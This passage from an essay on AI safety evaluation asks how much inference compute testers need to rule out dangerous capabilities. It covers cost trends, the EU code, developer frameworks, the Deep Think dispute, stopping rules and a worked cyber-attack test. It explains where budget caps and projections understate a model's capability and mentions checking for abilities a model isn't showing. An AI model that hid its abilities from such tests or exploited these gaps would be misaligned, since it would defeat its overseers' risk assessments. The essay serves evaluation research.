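| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | A $10 million task after three years |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | $67,000 ($6,500–$680,000) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | $6,300 ($570–$69,000) |
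| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 4.7× (0.7–32) | $98,000 ($300–$32 million) |

The SWE-bench Verified estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes an increase in cost. The rate also varied with performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. At the slower rate, the $10 million task would still cost about $2 million after three years.

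*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites earlier work that found faster declines, with prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to measuring the cost of a whole benchmark, since newer models often cost less per token but use more tokens. Their data also start later, so they exclude any unusually fast declines when the market was new.

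The decline may not continue at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition, which can cut profit margins only so far. If only the algorithmic part continued, the $10 million task would still cost about $370,000 after three years. The benchmarks also cost far less to run than such a task. Half of the models on the GPQA Diamond price frontier could run the test for $0.08 or less, so we don't know whether the cost of a $10 million task would fall at a similar rate.

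The price of a capability can also fall without the tested model getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing a proprietary model's token prices, so most of the decline for proprietary models must come from newer models that reach the same score for less. The $10 million task might still cost close to $10 million with the tested model, while a successor could do it for a fraction of that. The successor would need its own evaluation. If the developer has released the weights, the tested model itself can become cheaper to use, because hardware improves and companies can compete to run it. People can also keep improving its scaffolds and fine-tuning it, and the developer can't withdraw it.

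Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as older levels of performance became cheaper, sometimes within months. On the AIME problems, Gundlach and colleagues found that a model costing $0.10 to test performed about as well as one costing $1.00 had three months earlier.

An evaluator who wants a negative result to stay valid for a year could start by testing with 5 to 10 times the attacker's current compute budget. That margin is probably generous for a model that outsiders can use only through the developer's service, and less generous for one whose weights are public.

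### What the EU code requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" in its appendix on evaluations. Its glossary defines state of the art as going beyond best practice. At a minimum, developers must also match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios and the conditions in which they expect people to use the model, including its scaffold and tools.

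Because the appendix covers test-time compute, the natural reading is that matching an attacker's capabilities includes matching the attacker's spending, though the appendix doesn't say so outright. One of the code's opening principles also says that risk assessment should cover the computing resources available at inference time, as far as developers can reasonably foresee them.

The developer writes the risk scenarios, so it has much influence over the budget it must match. If its scenarios involve only amateurs, a small budget might be enough. The code limits this freedom by naming risks that every signatory has to consider. For cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, these include lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the impact they can achieve. Lower barriers matter most for people with few resources, but greater impact could also come from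 attackers who already have a lot of money and skill, so a developer that tests only for amateurs would probably miss part of the risk.

The code's glossary describes non-state groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. This definition concerns break-ins at an organisation, and the appendix on evaluations doesn't use it, but it gives an idea of the scale of an attacker's budget. A group that spent half of that maximum on model calls could pay for about 50,000 runs at AISI's average of $10 each. Evaluators can't match that on every task, so they have to extrapolate from smaller budgets.

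Evaluators need time as well as compute. The code says that at least 20 business days, including design and analysis, is appropriate for most evaluations. Four seven-day runs like those on *MirrorCode*, made one after another, would fill those four calendar weeks, so the code's compute budgets also have to allow for parallel runs. Independent external evaluators are entitled to adequate time and resources on the same terms.

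The code also requires a developer to check, at least once every 12 months after releasing a model, that its safety framework suits how people use its models now and how it expects them to use the models over the next 12 months. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses. The code suggests inference compute as one trigger, so a developer could, for example, test a model again when launching a mode that uses far more compute.

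### What developers' frameworks say

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that the company's evaluators seek to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model in each risk scenario. The passage doesn't give an amount of compute or mention fine-tuning by name. The framework also says that evaluations should be conservative because attackers may put much more effort into elicitation than the company's own testers.

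The company's safety margin is in capability, not in compute. It sets an "alert threshold" meant to warn it when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or change the threshold. The margin can also make up for some under-elicitation, but only if the test's budget is high enough to show that the model is getting close.

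Some of Google DeepMind's dangerous levels already specify whose resources matter. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns how much a model helps "low to medium resourced actors", compared with what they could do without generative AI. The level for cyberattacks doesn't specify a group. The level for automating AI research is the most explicit, because a model reaches it only when it can do the work of any of the company's research teams focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

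For AI research, the developer is the user with the largest budget. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it allows itself to judge the risk partly by how much its models speed up its own work. That speedup may be more informative than any test with a capped budget.

OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability leaves out cost. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, whether each attack costs $100 or $10 million. Testers therefore don't have to guess what attackers can afford, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks the capability, because they can't test every possible budget. The definition may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework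 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### The Deep Think dispute

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use much more compute to answer a question. In February 2026, Google released an updated version, which scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google published no safety report with the release. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that such a large jump in capability called for one. He also argued that companies have a bad incentive if they can publish nothing and avoid the scrutiny that others get for disclosing risks.

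Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* and reports that Google didn't think the improvement triggered its framework's requirements. Google did say it had run additional safety tests and would share the results.

Brown, who works at OpenAI, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong issue. He argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for more inference could already far exceed Deep Think's performance. He proposed measuring in advance what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. If that were standard practice, he said, releasing Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety compared with Gemini 3 Pro, beyond giving casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

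Mowshowitz thinks this easier access is important because much of the difficulty of using more inference is working out how to use it well, so a malicious user gains a lot when a developer sells a finished version. He argues that if outsiders could already build a scaffold as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one when it released that model, and if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. He and Brown disagree about how much the product itself adds, but on either view, somebody has to test at the larger budget.

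The updated Deep Think then turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google had not yet released. The ARC-AGI-2 scores show how much this matters. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* gives the scores for the older model.

| Model | Ordinary mode | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% (preview version) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Deep Think raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14 points at 100 times the cost. Switching to the newer model without Deep Think raised it by 46 points. Outsiders who combined many calls to Gemini 3 Pro would therefore probably not have matched the updated Deep Think on this test, although a better scaffold than Google's preview might have come closer. Brown's general argument still holds, but estimates of what outsiders can buy must start from the models they can use.

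The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) focused its full evaluation on Deep Think mode and, for cyberattacks, tested the model both with and without it. After accounting for the cost of inference, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode. Even at high levels of inference, its results didn't suggest greater capability. The first finding matters for a small group with a fixed budget, which would do better with the ordinary mode, while the second matters more for a state. Together they suggest that Deep Think added little to the cyber risk from Gemini 3.1 Pro, despite its higher score on ARC-AGI-2. But the card doesn't specify how much compute it counts as "high levels of inference", so we can't tell whether the finding covers an attacker with $1,000 to spend on a task, let alone one with $10 million.

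## When to stop spending

Evaluators who know whose compute budget to match can still rarely spend that much on every task. They need a rule for when to stop, and it has to work before anyone knows whether the model can do the task. Some rules set a cap in advance, based on how much compute the task should need. Others raise the cap until the results stop changing.

### Caps set in advance

One way to set a cap is to estimate how many tokens an efficient solution would use and allow a multiple of that. METR set its 500,000-token cap for GPT-4 this way in 2024, aiming for at least ten times that estimate, and the cap was high enough for GPT-4.

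A tenfold margin in tokens allows only about three times as many steps if the count includes the whole conversation again at every step, as METR's did. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a run of n steps processes about 1,000 × n² tokens. A seven-step solution then takes about 50,000 tokens, and 500,000 tokens allow only 22 steps. METR's most elaborate agent could take even fewer steps, because a second model had to read everything to rate the possible actions, which roughly doubled the tokens per step.

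The rule also requires knowing how many tokens an efficient solution uses, which evaluators can only guess for a task that no model has solved. For example, no model completed AISI's The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had guessed 2 million and set the budget at ten times that would have recorded only failures.

Evaluators can predict how many tokens a task needs from how long it takes people, which is usually easier to find out, but only roughly. If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens, a ten-hour task would take 5 to 10 million based on AISI's stated exponents, but about 80 million based on the steeper growth in its examples. These figures are for the success that uses the fewest tokens, so the cap should be several times higher.

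METR's 2024 example protocol instead sets the budget to at least twice the cost of the human work. For a ten-hour task and an expert who charges $150 an hour, that is at least $3,000 per run. AISI's most expensive runs, which were capped at 50 million tokens, cost just under $60. If those runs used their whole allowance, $3,000 would buy about 2.5 billion tokens, which is 30 times the highest estimate above, even though both budgets are scaled to human time.

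Scaling to human cost has the advantage of separating the two reasons for rising costs that Redwood Research distinguishes, larger tasks and more effort on the same task, because it holds spending constant as a fraction of what a person would charge. But it can't show whether a larger fraction would help. It also fails when different tasks are hard for people and models. An expert may recognise a flaw in five minutes from experience, while a model needs hours of trial and error to find it, and the cap would then be far too low.

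### Caps set by the results

An evaluator can also keep raising the budget until the capability curve flattens. This works if the curve flattens only once, at the end. Suppose half the tasks in a test need about 1 million tokens and the other half about 20 million. The score climbs to 50% by 2 million tokens and stays there until well past 10 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million because the curve was flat would miss half the tasks the model can solve.

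On other tests, the curve may never flatten within the evaluator's budget. Scores in AISI's cyber evaluations rose by about the same number of points with every doubling of the budget, so there was no reason to stop at one doubling rather than the next. MIRI found a plateau for models from every release period it studied, so a stopping point may usually exist, but the evaluator needs a large enough budget to reach it.

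AISI is working on a different version of the stopping rule, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". It checks whether more compute still expands the model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve at all. A score can keep rising after reach stops growing because the model solves the same tasks more reliably, and this rule ignores those gains. It could save a lot of money if the evaluator mainly wants to know which tasks the model can solve.

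Stopping when reach stops growing would be the wrong rule for a threshold based on success rates. Suppose a model solves a task in 2 of 20 runs with 2 million tokens and in 12 of 20 with 50 million. If two successes are enough to count a task as within reach, this one counts at both budgets, although the success rate has risen from 10% to 60%. AISI reports reliability as well as reach at each budget, which would reveal the difference. Reach also stops growing when a model has solved every task in the test, and the budget at which that happens is informative only about that test.

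### The lowest cost per success

Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March 2026 study, proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack is economically feasible. It is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lets more runs finish, and the cost per success falls. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem. AISI and Irregular found this low point on subsets of their difficult tasks and suggest that evaluators look for it to measure as much capability as possible without overspending.

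The dip marks the most economical budget, but this can be much smaller than the budget that reveals the most capability. This is true in AISI's example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The table's figures are calculated by assuming that a 50-million-token run costs $10, that cost is proportional to tokens, and that the success rate follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale between and around the two points.

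| Cap (tokens) | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | $8 |
| 2.9 million | $0.58 | 8% | $7 |
| 10 million | $2 | 17% | $11 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | $33 |

The cheapest successes come at about 2.9 million tokens, where the model succeeds 8% of the time. If the threshold for extra safeguards were 20%, an evaluator who stopped at the dip would put the model well below it. (Successful runs end early, which would reduce the $33 to about $26, but this doesn't change the pattern.)

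On a straight line of this kind, the dip always comes early. Let B₀ be the budget at which the curve leaves zero, here about 1.05 million tokens. Cost per success is then proportional to

B / ln(B/B₀),

which is lowest when ln(B/B₀) = 1, or B = 2.7 × B₀. The slope of the curve doesn't appear in this result. A model that climbs to 90% with more tokens has its dip in the same place as one that climbs to 30%.

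Averaging over tasks also hides the tasks that a small budget did not solve. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. For those tasks, the cost per success at 10 million tokens is infinite, because no run of that length succeeded. The average still makes the small budget look efficient because the easier tasks supply enough successes.

An attacker who can fail without consequence and recognise a success should choose the cheapest budget, since 20 attempts at $0.40 cost $8 and produce one success on average. An attacker who gets only one attempt has to weigh the value of success against its cost. METR's 2026 review of capability measures describes this as choosing the spending that gives the best result net of cost. If a success is worth $100 in the example above, the best budget for a single attempt is about 39 million tokens, which gives a 28% chance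 of success for about $8. The expected gain is then $20, compared with $7 at the dip.

Cost per success is still useful for estimating what an attack would cost. With a limit of 1,000 turns, Irregular's runs cost on average less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most medium and hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Dividing these figures by the success rate gives a cost that can be compared with an expert's fee. But a single extra success can halve an estimate based on one success, and with no successes, cost per success can't be calculated, so it has no minimum to find.

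### Projecting from cheaper runs

If the largest budgets are too expensive to test, an evaluator could test smaller ones and project the results. Noam Brown proposes plotting performance against compute, which would give the evaluator a curve to extend. Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that attackers will spend heavily when the payoff justifies it. He proposes estimating risk at several levels of effort and labelling each safety claim with the conditions under which it holds. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but lists whether this can work as an open question.

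The simplest projection plots the success rate against the logarithm of tokens used and extends a straight line. Suppose that out of 100 long runs, 10 had succeeded by 1 million tokens and 20 by 10 million. The line then reaches 30% at 100 million. Even if the true curve is straight, chance variation in those 100 runs gives the projection a 95% interval of about 17% to 43%, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model is above a threshold of 20%. A curve that bends would add to the error. The evaluator can check for a bend by projecting from the first part of the data to the cap and comparing the result with the success rate observed there.

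Projecting to more runs of the same length is easier because the pass@k formula applies to each task, but differences in success rates between tasks complicate the projection. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. This method treats the estimates for different values of k as separate evidence, although they come from the same attempts, and it sometimes predicts that a model will solve more than 100% of the problems.

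Their method estimates how success rates vary across the problems. It assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β, and chooses the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. If the fit gives α = 1 and β = 9, for example, the predicted pass@k is k/(k + 9), so the model would solve 10% of problems with one attempt, 53% with ten and 92% with a hundred.

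Kazdan and colleagues also give hard problems more attempts. Each new attempt goes to a problem with the fewest successes so far, because a problem the model solves half the time is little help in predicting what a thousand attempts would add. They tested the whole method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and eliciting harmful answers. Its predictions were closer to the true results than those of the earlier methods, though the researchers could not easily separate the benefit of the sampling from that of the fit.

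The method assumes that every problem has a success rate above zero, so it predicts that the model will eventually solve everything, which is wrong if some tasks are impossible for it. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover agents that learn from feedback on earlier attempts. And it projects only the effect of adding more runs, so a good forecast for 1,000 runs of 2 million tokens doesn't apply to one run of 2 billion.

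Jones and colleagues instead project how likely the most effective prompt in a large set is to produce a harmful answer. They estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer, for each prompt in a small set and extrapolate from the ten highest values. In their model, −log p for the best prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works one time in a million and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, so the next two values are about 2.7 and 1.8. The best of 10,000 prompts should therefore work about one time in 460, and the best of 100,000 about one time in 60.

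When researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn that a rare failure will become common, but too rough to show that a model is just below a threshold. Across their tests of the most effective prompt, the forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

### A curve still at zero

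None of these methods helps much when the model has never succeeded. A straight line through zeros stays at zero, so on The Last Ones it would have predicted failure at any budget, yet models have since completed the attack with larger budgets. The beta method has the same problem if there are no successes on any task, because the best fit pushes α towards zero and predicts no success in any number of runs. If the model has solved other tasks, the fit assigns the unsolved ones a small chance of success, but only because it assumes that no task is impossible.

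Jones and colleagues can sometimes measure the probability of an output too rare to show up in samples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an evaluator who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence without waiting for it to do so. This method doesn't carry over directly to a ten-hour attack, because no single text represents success. The evaluator could take a record of a successful attack and measure how likely the model is to choose the decisive command at each point, but this covers only one route to success.

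For long tasks, a more promising approach is to look for a measure that isn't zero, which could be partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, or performance on shorter tasks of the same kind. Suppose the model's successful runs use as few as 0.5 million tokens on one-hour tasks, 1 million on two-hour tasks and 2.5 million on five-hour tasks. If the pattern continues, a ten-hour task should take about 5 million. If the model still fails with 50 million, a lack of tokens is a less likely explanation, and the evaluator should look for a missing skill or a fault in the scaffold. The projection could be wrong, but evaluators can test it with the longer runs.

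### Testing as a decision

The rules so far look for a property of the curve. An evaluator can instead ask whether more testing is worth its price. Let q be the chance that further runs would change the conclusion, L the cost of the wrong conclusion they would correct, and c the cost of the runs, including any delay. More testing is worthwhile while

q × L > c.

Suppose a model has failed a task at 10 million tokens, ten runs at 50 million would cost $600, and wrongly reporting that the model can't do the task would cost $1 million. The runs are worth making if they have more than a 0.06% chance of changing the conclusion. AISI saw 8% of tasks solved only between those two budgets, which gives a rough idea of the chance. At 8%, the runs would prevent an expected loss of $80,000. The chance is probably higher for a task still unsolved at 10 million, because the 8% is a share of all tasks,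 including those already solved by then.

Each failure lowers the value of the next run. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the model can do the task and would succeed in half its runs, and a 92% chance that it can't do it at all. After ten failures, the chance that it has the ability is below 0.01%. An eleventh run would be worth about $42, less than its $60 price, so the evaluator should stop. But if a capable model would succeed in only 5% of runs, the evaluator should stop after 84 failures instead. The stopping point depends mostly on how often a model with the hidden ability the evaluator is worried about would succeed.

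The formula helps least with the worst harms. If a wrong conclusion could contribute to thousands of deaths, L is so large that almost any further test seems worthwhile. But the evaluator has a fixed budget of money and time, and should spend it on the test most likely to change an important conclusion.

Those limits are tightening. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and soaring compute costs are straining evaluators, and that some testers get far less time than before. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a public comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. The cost of a single full run of one of those benchmarks can vary by four orders of magnitude.

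An evaluator who can't afford to rule out a capability can assume the model has it. Under METR's 2024 protocol, if the 95% interval for a model's score still includes the threshold, the evaluator should either repeat all the tasks until the interval excludes it, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. The second choice may lead the developer to pay for safeguards it didn't need, but if those cost less than the further runs, it makes sense to stop testing and add them.

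### A ten-hour task from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a simulated company network, a task that takes an expert ten hours. The figures in this example are hypothetical unless a source is named.

The reference actor is someone working alone who can spend $300 on model calls per target. An expert would charge $1,500, so this person can't hire one. The evaluator assumes a price of $1 per million tokens, based on AISI's most expensive runs.

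**The first cap** is 30 million tokens, three times the 10 million expected if token use is proportional to human time. A run costs at most $30, so the actor can afford ten. The evaluator plans 300 runs because, if all of them fail, the zero-success bound puts the actor's chance of any success in ten runs at no more than about 10%.

Before the test starts, the evaluator picks 30 of those 300 runs for the tenfold increase and lets them continue to 300 million tokens. The same $300 would buy the actor one run of that length. Thirty failures would also put an upper bound of about 10% on the actor's chance of success.

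The evaluator doesn't tell the model its token cap, so the first 30 million tokens of each longer run also count as a 30-million-token run. However, METR points out that an agent might choose a different strategy if it knew its cap, and that ideally it would be told.

**The fine-tuning check** tests whether the model has an ability it isn't showing. The expert records solutions to three tasks similar to the test task, since training on the test task would give away the answer. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on these solutions and gives it 30 runs of up to 30 million tokens each. If the copy can do the task at least 10% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 96% or higher.

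The training itself may be cheap. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes raising a cyber agent's performance by over 40% with less than $36 of computing time. One method was fine-tuning the agent on its own successes, although refining its prompts showed the most potential. The evaluator allows $1,000 because a larger model costs more to train.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| The expert completes the task in the test environment | $1,500 |
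| 30 runs of up to 300 million tokens | $9,000 |
| The expert solves three similar tasks | $4,500 |
| Fine-tuning | $1,000 |
| 30 runs of the fine-tuned copy | $900 |
| 270 more runs of up to 30 million tokens | $8,100 |
| 20 hours of reading the records | $3,000 |
| **Total** | **$28,000** |

The order matters because one genuine success would settle the question. The long runs and the fine-tuned copy are the most likely to produce one, so they come before the 270 repeats. If the model succeeds early, the evaluator saves $8,100.

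Suppose every run uses its whole allowance and fails. The records show that the long runs made nearly all their progress in the first 60 million tokens. The report could then state:

> The model did not complete this task in any of 300 runs of up to 30 million tokens, even when 30 of them were continued to 300 million. It also failed in all 30 runs after fine-tuning on similar tasks. With this scaffold and at current prices, $300 buys ten runs of 30 million tokens or one of 300 million. In either case, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is about 10%.

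Another tenfold increase, to 3 billion tokens, would cost $90,000 for 30 runs. It might change the conclusion about a richer actor, but not about this one, who can't afford even one such run. If a wrong conclusion costs $1 million, the runs would need at least a 9% chance of changing the conclusion to be worth paying for, and the chance is probably lower because progress ended early.

The same method soon becomes unaffordable for the evaluator when the attacker is richer. The 300 runs of the original model cost $17,100, or 57 times the actor's budget. For a group with $100,000 per target, the equivalent test would cost $5.7 million for this one task. The evaluator would have to either project from partial progress and shorter tasks, with much less confidence, or treat the model as if it had the capability.
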